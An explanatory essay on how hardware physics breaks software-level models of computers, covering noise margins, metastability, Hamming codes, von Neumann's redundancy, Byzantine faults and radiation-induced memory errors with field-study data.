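# Leaky abstractions in computing: when hardware physics breaks software-level models

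## How a computer is built in layers, and what it means for a layer to leak

A digital computer is made of transistors and wires, but people program it as though it were a mathematical device. A programmer writes instructions that act on bits, each of them a 0 or a 1, and assumes that a stored bit keeps its value until an instruction changes it. The programmer is relying on an abstraction layer, which is a description of the machine, in terms of gates, instructions or a programming language, that hides how the level below works. An abstraction leaks when the level below changes something the description treats as fixed or reveals something it treats as hidden. Some leaks slow a program by a few milliseconds. Others start in the physics of the hardware, as when a particle of radiation flips a bit in memory, or when an attacker works out a password from the time a processor takes to fetch data.

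### From the transistor to the programming language

The transistor is at the bottom of the stack. In a digital chip it works as a switch, with the voltage on one terminal controlling whether current can flow between two others. Designers wire a few transistors together to make a logic gate, a circuit that computes one simple function of its inputs. An inverter, for example, turns a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0.

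Voltages are continuous, and every real component introduces small errors in them. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Digital Abstraction* (2017), a set of notes for an undergraduate course, shows the effect of these errors in a machine that doesn't use bits. The machine represents the brightness of each point in a picture by a voltage V between 0 and 1 volt, and sends it through a chain of blocks, some of which copy V while others turn it into 1 − V. With an even number of inverting blocks, the picture should come out unchanged, but it comes out blurred because each block adds a small error. V plus a small error is also a valid voltage for a slightly different picture, so later blocks can't separate the error from the signal, and the picture gets worse as the chain gets longer.

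Digital designers avoid this by using only two ranges of voltage, a low one for 0 and a high one for 1, with a forbidden zone between them in which a gate may do anything. They also set stricter limits on a gate's output than on its input. In an example from MIT OpenCourseWare, an inverter must send a 0 at 0.5 volts or less and a 1 at 3.5 volts or more, but it must accept anything up to 1 volt as a 0 and anything from 3 volts upwards as a 1. The half-volt difference on each side is the noise margin. Suppose that one gate sends a 0 at 0.5 volts and a neighbouring wire adds 0.4 volts of interference. The next inverter receives 0.9 volts, still reads it as a 0, and sends a 1 at 3.5 volts or more, so the interference goes no further. If the wire had added 0.6 volts, the input would have been 1.1 volts, which is in the forbidden zone, and the inverter's output would no longer be guaranteed. Engineers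 set the margins by predicting how much noise a circuit will meet, so the reliability of even a single bit depends on that prediction.

Gates also need time. After its inputs change, a gate's output can pass through invalid voltages until a rated maximum, the propagation delay, has run out. Designers therefore place registers, which are small memory circuits, between blocks of gates and drive them all from one clock signal. At each tick a register copies whatever is on its input and holds it until the next tick. As MIT OpenCourseWare's *Sequential Logic* (2017) explains, the copy is reliable only if the input holds still for a short "setup time" before the tick and a "hold time" after it. The first requirement sets the speed of the whole machine:

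clock period ≥ register delay + gate delay + setup time

In the course's example these come to 3, 5 and 2 nanoseconds, so the period must be at least 10 nanoseconds, which allows at most 100 million ticks a second. The voltages between ticks do not matter, because registers copy them only at a tick. Delays vary between copies of a chip, so manufacturers measure each copy and sell the faster ones at a higher clock speed.

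The instruction set architecture (ISA) sits above the clocked circuits and defines what each machine instruction does to registers and memory. The designers of RISC-V, an open ISA, describe it as the interface to a wide variety of possible chips. They tried to leave out details such as the layout of the cache, the small fast memory where a processor keeps copies of data it may need again. They also require that accesses to main memory have no visible side effects. The operating system is the next layer. It shares the hardware among programs, usually giving each one a virtual address space, a range of memory that looks like the program's own. The programming language is the top layer. *General principles*, a chapter of a draft of the C++ standard, defines C++ in terms of an "abstract machine" and requires a real computer to reproduce only that machine's observable behaviour.

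### Spolsky's law and its critics

The programmer Joel Spolsky popularized the idea in *The Law of Leaky Abstractions* (2002): "All non-trivial abstractions, to some degree, are leaky." His main example is TCP, the protocol that carries web pages and email. TCP runs on top of IP, a more basic protocol that may lose packets of data, damage them or deliver them in the wrong order. TCP checks what arrives, has missing data resent and restores the order, so that a program receives a reliable stream. But TCP cannot deliver a message through a severed cable, and if the network is overloaded the message arrives very slowly. In both cases, the program is affected by network problems that TCP is meant to hide. Several of Spolsky's other examples concern only speed. A program that goes through a large table of numbers row by row may run far faster than one that goes column by column, although both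 compute the same thing.

Critics objected within days. Tsai (2002) argued in *Leaky Abstractions* that an abstraction is an idea, like a specification. It can be the wrong idea for a purpose, but only an implementation can fail. On this view, Spolsky's complaint that leaks drag programmers down is a tautology, much like blaming software failures on bugs. In *The Hole At The End Of The Pipe*, Glyph (2009) disputed the TCP example. TCP includes a carefully specified "broken connection", which spares the programmer from knowing the many ways delivery can go wrong, so Glyph considers it part of the abstraction rather than a leak. Another objection, which appears in Jeff Atwood's Coding Horror essay *All Abstractions Are Failed Abstractions*, is that software for arithmetic on very large integers gives exactly the same answers whatever multiplication circuit lies underneath. The law is also hard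 to test, as a HackerNoon essay observes, because its defenders can dismiss any abstraction that holds as trivial, and the qualifier "to some degree" is very broad.

These objections disprove the claim that "all" abstractions leak, at least if we judge an abstraction only by what it guarantees. 8th Light's *How Effective Abstractions Are Opinionated* allows for "sound" abstractions, which a programmer can trust completely for what they are asked to do. But people also rely on things an abstraction doesn't guarantee, such as speed. Atwood found that a database took 827 milliseconds to return 48 full records in one query. He calculated that fetching the 48 identifiers first and then each record separately would take about 404. The query's answer was correct, but the page was still slow. Keles made the same distinction in 2025, writing that database engines give strong guarantees about their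 answers but almost none about their timing.

The better reply is that every abstraction's promise has preconditions. Surfing Complexity's *Abstractions and implicit preconditions* (2020) explains that the world has to be in a certain state for an abstraction to hold, and that its user may not know which state that is. Large-integer arithmetic is exact provided that the processor multiplies small integers correctly and the memory keeps the digits. Glyph's defence of TCP works because the specification allows for failure, and a program can learn that the connection broke. If a bit of a number silently flips in memory, a program that loads the number gets the wrong value and no notice of the error.

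### An exact definition

Much of the quarrel comes from the looseness of the word, and a diagram from the theory of computation tightens it. Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2013), in *When does a physical system compute?*, wanted a test for whether a physical object is computing or merely undergoing physics. The test has four ingredients:

- p, the physical state of the device, such as the voltages in a chip;
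- R, the representation, which turns a physical state into an abstract one (high voltage to 1, low voltage to 0);
- H, the physical process that carries p to a later state;
- C, the rule that the software-level description gives for the same step.

There are two routes from p to an abstract result. One abstracts first and then applies the rule, which gives C(R(p)). The other lets the physics run and abstracts afterwards, which gives R(H(p)). When the two agree, the diagram commutes, and the device can stand in for the rule. This is what makes a computer useful. To add 01 and 10, a user sets some voltages, waits, and reads off 11 without ever having worked out the sum. A leak, in the strict sense, is a case in which the routes disagree:

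R(H(p)) ≠ C(R(p))

*When does a control system compute?* (Horsman, Stepney and colleagues, 2026) restates the test for devices with continuous outputs by allowing an error ε. The diagram counts as commuting if the two results lie within ε of each other. This tolerance doesn't apply to a single bit, which is either right or wrong.

The definition settles some of the argument over Spolsky's law. Tsai is right that a rule cannot fail on its own, because a leak belongs to a rule and a device taken together. Glyph is right about the chewed cable: if C allows "connection broken" as an outcome, the two routes still agree. Whether there is a leak also depends on which layer supplies C and R. *Novel models of computation from novel physical substrates* (2026) makes this dependence explicit by saying that a system performs a computation "given the representation". For example, if an error-correcting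 code (extra stored bits that allow a limited number of flips to be repaired) corrects a flipped bit before any program reads it, the flip is a leak at the level of the memory cell but not in memory as the program sees it.

A single bit in main memory illustrates the definition. Main memory, or DRAM, stores each bit as charge on a tiny capacitor behind a transistor switch. The switch is imperfect and the charge slowly drains away, so the memory has to read and rewrite every bit periodically, about every 10 milliseconds according to MIT OpenCourseWare. The software rule is that a bit keeps its value if no instruction accesses it, or C(b) = b.

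Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a full cell holds 1 volt, that R maps anything above 0.5 volts to 1 and anything below it to 0, and that the voltage after t milliseconds is e^(−t/40). The bit starts as a 1, so the abstract route always gives 1. After 10 milliseconds the physical route gives 0.78 volts, which also reads as 1. The routes agree, the refresh restores the cell to 1 volt, and the software model holds even though the physical state was changing. Now suppose that a disturbance removes 0.3 volts just before the refresh. The cell is left at 0.48 volts and reads as 0, while the abstract route still gives 1, so the abstraction has leaked. The refresh then makes the error worse by writing back the value it has just read, which replaces a weak 1 with a full-strength 0. A late refresh would do the same without any disturbance, because the voltage falls below 0.5 after about 28 milliseconds.

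Both cases are soft errors, because the cell is undamaged and rewriting the bit would correct it. The errors come from a wrong assumption about how much charge the cell could lose between refreshes.

### Wrong results and revealed secrets

Unlike the flipped bit, which changes a result, a second kind of leak reveals information while leaving every result correct. The commuting diagram alone does not detect it. Suppose a program returns the same answer whether a secret bit is 0 or 1, but takes 100 nanoseconds if the bit is 0 and 200 if it is 1. Both routes through the diagram agree on the values that the software describes, but anyone who can time the program can learn the bit. This is because the representation R omits the elapsed time, which depends on the secret.

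Spolsky's slow memory fetches are a harmless form of this effect. Such delays become dangerous when someone who should not see the data can measure them. An instruction set that leaves out the cache has no rule about what the cache may reveal. RISC-V, for instance, lets a processor make certain reads, such as fetching instructions, "arbitrarily early and speculatively", before it is clear that they will be needed. A chip can follow every such rule and still leak a secret through timing, so checking its results against the manual will not reveal the fault. Finding it requires a separate check of whether two runs that should look alike to an outsider actually do.

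### Chance, an adversary, or a search

Leaks of either kind can be triggered by chance or by malice, and the trigger determines which reliability figures are meaningful. Metastability is a well-studied fault that occurs by chance. A register stores its bit in a loop of two inverters, which is stable at 0 and at 1 but has a balance point in between. If an outside signal, such as a key press, changes just as the register copies it, the loop may start near the balance point and stay there for a while, neither 0 nor 1. According to MIT OpenCourseWare (2017), no circuit can guarantee a decision within a fixed time, even with perfectly reliable parts. However, the probability that the loop is still undecided falls exponentially with waiting time. Adding a second register gives the first one a full clock period to settle, which can stretch the time between failures from hours to years or decades.

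Kinniment (2009), in lecture slides on these circuits, says that waiting 35 of the circuit's time constants reduces failures to about one a century. Each time constant cuts the probability that the circuit is still metastable by a factor of e, so after 35 the probability has fallen to roughly 6 in 10^16 of its starting value. This figure is for a single circuit, and a chip with many of them fails more often. Kinniment also warns that inputs can be "malicious", always causing metastability. Such inputs make failures more likely because much of the safety depends on inputs rarely arriving at the worst moment.

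When chance causes a leak, engineers can plan using averages, such as how often particles strike or how much noise a wire picks up. Averages help little against an attacker, who can learn which pattern of memory accesses disturbs a neighbouring cell and repeat it millions of times a second, as in Rowhammer. The third trigger is a search process, such as an evolutionary algorithm that tries thousands of candidate designs on a real chip and keeps those that score best. The algorithm has no model of the physics and no intent to break anything, but it keeps whatever raises the score, so the winning design may come to depend on a stray electrical effect, as happened with some circuits evolved from 1995 onwards.

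According to Horsman and colleagues, a device can be used as a computer only if its makers have tested their theory of it "in relevant situations". For chance faults, engineers can estimate which situations are relevant from the environment where the machine will run. An attacker looks for situations the engineers missed, and a search over possible designs can also reach them just by trying enough candidates.

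## Reliable machines from unreliable parts, from 1950

Early computers broke down so often that their designers had to reason about the hardware as well as the program. Two computers that Bell Telephone Laboratories built for the US Army contained 8,900 relays, which are switches moved by electromagnets. *Error Detecting and Error Correcting Codes* (Hamming, 1950) reports that two or three of these relays failed every day. The machines checked their own work, so a failure rarely caused a wrong answer, but it often halted the calculation. A biography of Richard Hamming from the University of St Andrews says that he left a long calculation running one Friday in 1947 and found on Monday that an error had stopped it early in the run. He reasoned that if the computer could detect an error, there should be a way for it to locate the error and correct it.

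No code can recover the original bits if any number of them may flip. Designers must therefore start from a fault model, a list of the ways the hardware may fail, and prove that the machine gives correct results as long as the hardware fails only in those ways.

### Hamming's code, and what two flips do to it

The simplest check is a parity bit, an extra bit chosen so that a word contains an even number of 1s. A single flip makes the number odd and reveals the error, but a second flip makes it even again, so the check misses both. Undetected errors become more likely as words get longer. If each bit flips with a small probability p and the word has 1/p bits, the word has no flips only 37% of the time and exactly two flips 18% of the time.

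A single parity bit also doesn't show where the error is. Hamming solved this by running several parity checks over overlapping sets of positions, so that the pattern of failed checks gives the position of the error in binary. In the seven-bit version, positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 hold four bits of data, and positions 1, 2 and 4 hold check bits. The first check covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7, the second covers 2, 3, 6 and 7, and the third covers 4, 5, 6 and 7. Three checks have eight possible outcomes, one for "no error" and one for an error in each of the seven positions.

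To store the number 12, which is 1100 in binary, the machine puts those four bits in the data positions and sets each check bit so that its group has an even number of 1s, which gives 0111100. The table shows what the decoder does after various flips. A failed check is written as 1 and a passed one as 0, with the third check on the left.

| Positions flipped | Word read | Failed checks | Position the decoder "corrects" | Number returned |
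|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0111100 | 000 | none | 12 |
| 5 | 0111000 | 101 | 5 | 12 |
| 5 and 6 | 0111010 | 011 | 3 | 2 |
| 5, 6 and 7 | 0111011 | 100 | 4 | 11 |

The code can correct a single flipped bit. In this example, two flips make the checks point to position 3, where the bit was correct. The decoder flips that bit, leaving three wrong bits instead of two. The result is a valid codeword, so later checks of the same kind won't catch the error.

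This happens because some valid words in the code differ in only three positions, so two errors can leave a word closer to the wrong codeword than to the right one. Hamming added an eighth bit that makes the number of 1s in the whole word even. After two flips the overall parity is still even, but some of the other checks fail. A single flip cannot produce this combination, so the machine can detect that it has an error it cannot repair. Three flips still defeat the code. In the last row of the table, they make the overall parity odd, as one flip would, so the decoder treats them as a single error and returns 11. Some later attacks on memory flip several bits of a word for this reason.

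### Von Neumann's majority organ

Hamming's fault model assumes that the decoder, which is also hardware, works correctly. The mathematician John von Neumann dropped that assumption in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures from 1952 that were published in 1956. He asked whether a machine could be reliable if every component, including the ones that check for errors, gave a wrong output with some probability ε. He wanted to treat error as "an essential part of the process", as important to the design as the intended logic.

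A stored bit shows why this is difficult. Suppose a component holds a bit by sending it round a loop, and flips it with probability ε on each cycle. The probability that the bit is correct falls towards one half, and its distance from one half is multiplied by 1 − 2ε each cycle. If ε is 1%, a bit that starts out correct has only about a 57% chance of being correct after 100 cycles. Gács (1986) states the general lesson that information stored anywhere in a computation decays, so the machine must actively maintain it.

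Von Neumann's maintenance device was the majority organ, a component with three inputs that outputs whatever at least two of them carry. Suppose that the three inputs should agree, and that each is wrong with probability η, independently of the others. At least two are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. The organ may then make an error of its own, which spoils a right answer or accidentally repairs a wrong one. The probability that the output is wrong is therefore

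η* = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

If ε is 8% and the inputs are wrong 30% of the time, one round of voting reduces the error to 26%, a second to 22% and a third to 19%. Further rounds bring it down to about 11%, where it stays. But if ε is 20%, the error grows with each round even when the inputs are wrong only 10% of the time. It rises to 22%, then 27%, then 31%, and eventually 50%, where the output carries no information.

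The boundary between these two outcomes is ε = 1/6. When the error rate is near one half, a perfect majority vote multiplies its distance from one half by 1.5, while the organ's own errors multiply that distance by 1 − 2ε. Voting can preserve the signal only if the product of these two factors exceeds 1, which requires ε to be less than 1/6. Above that rate, each extra layer of voters loses more information than it restores.

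The limit of 1/6 applies to the most favourable case, in which all three inputs ought to be the same. For a complete machine, whose components also have to do logic on differing inputs, von Neumann's first construction needed ε below 0.73%. The construction also roughly tripled the number of components for every step in the calculation, so one 160 steps deep would have needed more components than there were thought to be electrons in the universe.

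His second construction, multiplexing, needed fewer parts. It carries each signal on a bundle of wires and reads the bundle as 1 if at least 93% of the wires are active and as 0 if at most 7% are. Restoring circuits shuffle the wires and take majority votes to bring the bundle back towards all active or all inactive. With parts that err once in 200 operations, von Neumann estimated that a machine of 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors. He called this impractical for the technology of the time, but the construction showed that a reliable machine could in principle be built entirely from unreliable parts.

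### Triple modular redundancy

Engineers took up a cheaper version of the idea, in which three copies of a module do the same work and a voting circuit passes on the majority's answer. Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, analysed it for computers that nobody could repair in use, such as those in spacecraft. Let r be the probability that one module works throughout the mission, and assume for now that the voter never fails. The system works if all three modules work, which has probability r³, or if exactly two do, which has probability 3r²(1 − r). Adding these gives

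R = r³ + 3r²(1 − r) = 3r² − 2r³

To see when triplication helps, subtract the reliability of a single module:

R − r = r(2r − 1)(1 − r)

For a module reliability r between 0 and 1, triplication improves reliability only when r is greater than 1/2. If r is 0.99, triplication cuts the chance of failure from 1% to 0.03%. If r is 0.4, it lowers reliability to 0.35, because two bad modules can outvote a good one.

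By the same formula, triplication can make a system less reliable on long missions. If a module fails at a constant rate, its r falls exponentially with time and passes 1/2 at about 0.69 of its mean lifetime, after which one module is more reliable than three. The triplicated system's mean lifetime is only five-sixths that of a single module. Lyons and Vanderkulk proposed dividing the computer into many small modules and triplicating each one, so that every r stays close to 1. They calculated that dividing a computer with a 37% chance of completing its mission into 67 triplicated modules would raise that chance to 95%, even with voters that sometimes fail. Finer division helps only up to a point, because every module adds more voters, and with enough of them the reliability falls towards zero.

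The derivation multiplies probabilities, so it holds only if the modules fail independently. Suppose each module fails in 1% of missions, but a tenth of those failures come from a shared cause, such as a power supply fault, that disables all three. The shared cause alone makes the system fail in 0.1% of missions, over three times the 0.03% that the formula gives. If every failure is shared, triplication does not improve reliability. Still, a NASA design guide called triplication with majority voting a popular scheme for space computers, and designers of aircraft computers use related schemes.

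### Circuits that cannot decide in time

Lyons and Vanderkulk reasoned that three binary outputs always have a clear majority. But a metastable register, stuck near its balance point, can put out a voltage that is neither a 0 nor a 1. Kinniment traces warnings about the problem back to 1952, but most designers assumed that a register would always settle within some fixed time. Chaney and Molnar (1973), in *Anomalous Behavior of Synchronizer and Arbiter Circuits*, photographed oscilloscope traces of common flip-flops, the circuits that store one bit in a register. When they changed the clock and data signals at almost the same moment, some outputs hovered between the two levels for an unpredictable time, and others swung back and forth several times before settling.

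Participants at a 1972 workshop had found that computers from several manufacturers were failing at significant rates when parts running on different clocks exchanged signals. Chaney and Molnar suggested that the same fault might have caused some unexplained crashes. In Washington University in St. Louis' *Metastability Lecture*, Molnar recalled an early machine that lost control this way even though it had a synchronizer, a circuit meant to give every flip-flop in its program counter the same signal to count or not to count.

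Lamport (1984), in *Buridan's Principle*, argued that no circuit design could remove the problem. The name comes from a philosopher's donkey that starves midway between two bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. In a computer, the choice is whether an outside device signaled before or after the processor checked. Let x be the time when the device's signal changes. If x is early enough, the deciding circuit ends up at 5 volts, meaning "before", and if x is late enough, it ends up at 0 volts, meaning "after". If the output voltage after any fixed waiting time depends continuously on x, it must pass through every value between 0 and 5 volts as x moves from early to late. Some range of arrival times therefore leaves the circuit at around 2.5 volts. Waiting longer narrows that range but never removes it.

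Lamport argued that the commonly suggested fix, having the circuit choose a default when it is undecided, fails because detecting indecision is another decision of the same kind. Random noise doesn't help either, because it is just as likely to push a circuit onto its balance point as off it. The assumption of continuity is more open to question. *Why You Can't Build an Arbiter* notes that some mathematical models that mix discrete and continuous variables allow a perfect arbiter, so a proof has to establish continuity rather than simply assert it. Lamport believed that quantum mechanics does not make a perfect arbiter possible but admitted that he had no general argument for this.

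The clock spares most of a computer's decisions from the problem, but for signals from outside, engineers can only make failure rare. Ginosar (2011), in *Metastability and Synchronizers*, derives how rare. Suppose that a flip-flop becomes metastable if its input changes within a short window T_W around a clock tick. With F_C ticks and F_D input changes a second, this happens T_W × F_C × F_D times a second. The fraction still unresolved after a waiting time S is e^(−S/τ), where τ is the circuit's time constant. Multiplying the two gives the rate of failures, and inverting it gives the mean time between failures:

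MTBF = e^(S/τ) / (T_W × F_C × F_D)

In Ginosar's main example, a flip-flop clocked a billion times a second becomes metastable two million times a second. But τ is only 10 picoseconds, so waiting one clock period, or 1,000 picoseconds, increases the time between failures to 4 × 10^29 years. Low voltage and extreme temperature can raise τ to 100 picoseconds. Then, even with far fewer input changes, waiting one period results in a failure every minute or two. Waiting two periods extends the time between failures to about a month, and waiting three extends it to over 1,000 years.

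A synchronizer's failure rate depends exponentially on the waiting time, so a modest design change can increase it enormously. In a University of Washington course example, a synchronizer that fails once in 25 million years with a 10 MHz clock fails every 1.33 seconds at 20 MHz, because the faster clock leaves less than half as much time to settle.

### Faults that look different to different observers

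A late decision does the most harm when several circuits depend on it. Ginosar describes a spacecraft whose power supply burned out on the ground after the craft had passed a year of tests. Its designers had fed one outside signal into two parallel synchronizers. One settled on 1 and the other on 0, and the mismatch switched on too many units at once.

Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, studied disagreements like this in a general form. A group of generals surrounds a city and must agree on a plan by messenger, but some may be traitors who tell different generals different things. The loyal generals must all choose the same plan, and if the commander is loyal, they must follow the commander's order. The generals represent processors, and the traitors represent faulty processors, which may send anything.

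Three generals cannot reliably coordinate if even one is a traitor. Suppose the commander tells Lieutenant A to attack, but Lieutenant B reports hearing "retreat". If B is the traitor, A must obey the loyal commander and attack. If the commander is the traitor and gave the lieutenants different orders, A receives the same messages, so A attacks in this case too. But here B really did hear "retreat" and, by the same reasoning, retreats, so the two loyal lieutenants act differently.

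A fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants passes on the order to the other two and follows the majority of the three versions received. If the commander is the traitor and sends "attack", "attack" and "retreat", all three lieutenants end up with the same list and all attack. If a lieutenant is the traitor, each loyal lieutenant still has two true copies of the order and one false one. In general, tolerating m traitors takes at least 3m + 1 generals, because 3m generals can be divided into three equal groups, and the argument for three generals then applies to the groups. *Investigating Byzantine Failure* also lists requirements of 2m + 1 independent communication channels and m + 1 rounds of messages. Digital signatures reduce the number of generals needed, but this assumes that a faulty processor cannot forge a signature.

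Triple modular redundancy needs only three modules because it assumes that the working ones receive the same input. Ensuring that they do is the Byzantine generals problem, and solving it requires a fourth module.

These faults can occur without malice. *Byzantine Fault Tolerance, from Theory to Reality* (Driscoll, Hall and colleagues, 2003) defines a Byzantine fault as any fault that presents different symptoms to different observers, and describes an ordinary electrical cause. A damaged transmitter puts a voltage between the levels for 0 and 1 on a shared wire. The receivers have slightly different thresholds, so one reads a 0 and another a 1. Engineers call this a signal "stuck at one-half".

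Check bits do not reliably catch a signal that receivers can read differently. In Hamming's seven-bit code, the words for 12 and 2 differ only at positions 3, 5 and 6. If a transmitter sends half-voltages at those three positions, one receiver can read a valid 12 and another a valid 2, and neither will detect an error. *Reconsidering Cyclic Redundancy Checks (2009)* gives a similar example for the check that USB uses on short messages. One ambiguous bit in the message and two in the check bits are enough for two receivers to accept different messages.

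A fault of this kind occurred in the Space Shuttle's electronics. According to NASA's *Test Stories*, a crack turned a diode into a capacitor, which weakened some of the bits on a data bus leading to the main computers. Some receivers could detect the weak bits and others could not, depending on small manufacturing variations.

### What every fault model assumes

These methods all depend on assumptions about the independence, number and kinds of faults. Von Neumann acknowledged that his own assumptions were unrealistic, because he had given every component the same constant error rate, although real error rates vary with a component's inputs, age and surroundings. He also warned that in a circuit with feedback, an error can return to the component that made it and persist, so that errors accumulate when, according to the calculation, they should cancel. This is why the wires in his bundles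 had to be shuffled.

The limit on the number of faults is just as important, because a method can do harm once the limit is passed, as when Hamming's decoder turns two wrong bits into three. The list of possible failures is the hardest to check. Lamport writes that metastability went unrecognized for years because engineers did not believe that their binary circuits could produce "1/2's". A designer who allowed only for wires stuck at 0 or 1 could have proved a system safe, and a voltage between the two could still have made it fail.

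The Byzantine model largely removes the need for such a list by letting a faulty processor do anything. But it still needs a limit on how many processors fail, and a flaw in a chip design they all share can exceed any limit by making them all fail at once. Attackers are a problem for the other methods too, because someone who can choose which bits flip can flip more than the one or two per word that a memory's code was built to handle.

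## Bit flips caused by radiation and heat, from 1978

In the late 1970s, random errors appeared in the Intel 2107, a DRAM chip released in 1974. These were soft errors, which left the chips undamaged. Timothy May and Murray Woods of Intel found the cause in 1978, as Rauch recounts in *Terrestrial radiation induced soft errors in integrated circuits*, a tutorial for engineers. The errors came from alpha particles, clusters of two protons and two neutrons that some radioactive elements emit as they decay. Alpha particles barely penetrate a millimetre of plastic, so the source had to be very close to the silicon. The source was traces of uranium and thorium in the chips' packaging.

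A year later, James Ziegler of IBM and William Lanford predicted that cosmic rays would also cause errors in computer memory. SRIM's *Trends in Electronic Reliability* calls their paper the first to predict these effects and traces the term "single event upset" to later work on neutrons at the US Naval Research Laboratory.

Cosmic rays had already caused such errors, but nobody had made the connection. In 1976, engineers at Los Alamos ran a Cray-1 supercomputer for six months and logged 152 parity errors in its memory. *First Record of Single Event Upset on the Ground* attributes the errors to neutrons that cosmic rays produce in the atmosphere.

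### From a particle's track to a wrong bit

An alpha particle passing through silicon knocks electrons loose from the atoms along its path. Each electron leaves behind a hole, a vacancy that behaves like a positive charge. According to *Soft Errors from Alpha Particles*, it takes about 3.6 electronvolts (eV) to create one electron-hole pair. A particle with 5 million eV that stops inside the chip therefore creates

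5,000,000 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 1.4 million pairs

The freed electrons carry about 222 femtocoulombs of charge, but a memory cell collects only some of it. Near the cell, an electric field separates the electrons from the holes before they can recombine and sweeps one or the other into the cell. Farther away, many pairs recombine, while other charges diffuse and may reach the cell by chance. The bit flips if the collected charge reaches the critical charge, the smallest amount that changes the cell's state.

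Suppose a full cell holds 30 femtocoulombs and the memory misreads it once half of that is gone. The critical charge is then 15 femtocoulombs, so the cell needs to collect only 7% of the charge along the track to cause a misread.

A neutron has no electric charge, so it creates electron-hole pairs only indirectly, when it hits the nucleus of an atom in the chip and the recoiling nucleus or its fragments create them. For *Radiation-induced errors in memory chips*, Peterson fired protons, neutrons and pions (short-lived particles) at memory chips of the kind used in aircraft. Measurements of the alpha particles that pions knock out of aluminium, a stand-in for silicon, indicated that such reaction products deposit the charge that causes the errors. Slow neutrons can also cause errors when a boron-10 nucleus absorbs one and emits an alpha particle. Manufacturers used purer packaging, which emits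 fewer alpha particles, and avoided boron compounds. That left fast neutrons as the main cause of soft errors in DRAM.

### Failure rates, altitude and chip size

Engineers measure these errors in FIT, or failures in time, where one FIT is one failure per billion hours of a device's operation. For a machine with many devices,

expected failures = FIT × number of devices × hours ÷ 1,000,000,000

The Cray-1's memory had about 70,000 chips, so 152 errors in six months correspond to roughly 500 FIT (failures per billion hours) per chip. At that rate, a single chip would average one error in 230 years, but the whole machine averaged one every 29 hours.

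The location contributed to the high rate. Air absorbs neutrons, and their number is commonly approximated as growing by a factor of e for every 130 grams less air above each square centimetre. Los Alamos, about 2,200 metres above sea level, has roughly 240 grams less air per square centimetre overhead than the coast, and so about six times as many neutrons. At airliner cruising altitude, the factor is in the hundreds.

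Shrinking a memory cell makes it less likely to be hit, but if the cell also stores less charge, a weaker hit can flip it. Govindavajhala and Appel reported in *Using Memory Errors to Attack a Virtual Machine* (2003) that DRAM had become more reliable per bit because new capacitor shapes kept the same capacitance in a smaller area. Static RAM, which processors use for caches, had error rates orders of magnitude higher than DRAM. When cells are packed closely, one particle can also flip several at once, and a code that repairs one bit per word can correct these errors only if neighbouring cells belong to different words.

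A particle that hits a logic gate usually does less harm than one that hits a stored bit. The gate's output changes for a moment, and this pulse causes an error only if a register copies it. If the pulse lasts 0.1 nanoseconds and the clock ticks once per nanosecond, most pulses fall between ticks and disappear. Others stop at a later gate whose output doesn't depend on the disturbed input. With a faster clock, registers copy more of the pulses. The resulting errors are harder to detect than flips in memory, because any check bits computed from the wrong value will match it.

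### Google's field study

Most early estimates of memory errors came from laboratories, where researchers made chips fail faster by exposing them to extreme conditions. *DRAM Errors in the Wild* (Schroeder, Pinheiro and Weber, 2009) instead reports errors in most of Google's servers from January 2006 to June 2008. Hardware in each server counted the errors that the error-correcting code repaired and those it detected but could not repair, and software read these counts. The servers used six hardware designs, with memory modules from several manufacturers.

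In a year, about a third of the Google machines studied and 8.2% of the memory modules had at least one corrected error. Uncorrectable errors occurred in 1.3% of the machines, and Google shut down each of these and replaced the module. The average error rate was 25,000 to 75,000 FIT (failures per billion hours) per megabit, compared with 200 to 5,000 in earlier studies. At the higher rate Google found, a one-gigabyte module would have about 1,800 to 5,400 errors a year.

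Random strikes cannot explain how these errors were distributed. The average module had 3,751 corrected errors a year. If they had arrived independently and at the same rate in every module, the chance of a module having none would be e^(−3751), or practically zero, but about 92% of modules had none. Among the affected modules, the median was 64 errors a year, and the worst fifth produced over 94% of the total. A module that had an error one month was also 35 to 228 times more likely to have another the next month. A defective cell would produce this pattern because it can fail every time the computer uses it.

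Two other findings in *DRAM Errors in the Wild* fit this explanation. At similar temperatures, busy machines had two to three times the error rate of less busy ones. This held even on hardware that regularly scanned all its memory, so the busy machines were not simply detecting more of their errors. Temperature made almost no difference once the analysis controlled for how busy the machines were, although temperatures varied by only about 20°C.

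However, Google's counters could not distinguish soft errors from hard errors, which come from lasting damage, so the conclusion that hard errors dominated was an inference. *Cosmic Rays Don't Strike Twice*, a follow-up with nearly 300 terabyte-years of data, also attributed a large fraction of errors to hard faults. Error counts exaggerate how common hard faults are relative to particle strikes, though, because one bad cell can add thousands of errors while a neutron may add only one.

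### What newer field data show

Radiation accounts for a larger share of faults than of errors. In a corrigendum to *A Systematic Study of DDR4 DRAM Faults in the Field*, Beigi, Cao and colleagues (2024) reported 72 FIT per chip for one manufacturer and 96 for another. At 72 FIT, a data centre with a million chips would have a new fault about every 14 hours. Multiplying each manufacturer's total by the share of each fault type gives the following rates.

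| Type of fault | Manufacturer A, FIT per chip | Manufacturer B, FIT per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Likely transient | 28.4 | 26.5 |
| Intermittent | 31.7 | 45.7 |
| Potentially permanent | 12.0 | 24.2 |

The manufacturers have almost the same rate of transient faults and differ mainly in recurring faults. This would fit with transient faults coming mainly from outside the chip and recurring ones from how the chip is made, although the fault types alone do not establish a cause. Transient faults are a minority, at 39% and 28% of the totals.

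The share of memory errors caused by defects may still be growing. According to *Cerberus* (2026), manufacturing variation and wear increasingly overshadow soft errors as DRAM shrinks. The paper also notes that errors in DDR5 memory often come in clusters of up to 16 bits in a single access, too many for a code that repairs one bit per word.

Memory errors in graphics processors (GPUs), which run most AI training, are spread very unevenly across time and machines. In *Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied 10,693 GPUs in three supercomputers. On one of them, Delta, 65% of the single-bit errors in a 388-day log occurred on one day, 71% of days had none, and only about 5% of GPUs had any. The rate of double-bit errors on another machine, Polaris, was over 2,500 times Delta's, so a FIT figure from one site can be badly wrong for another.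 Unlike the Google study, this one found no strong link between errors and how busy the processors were.

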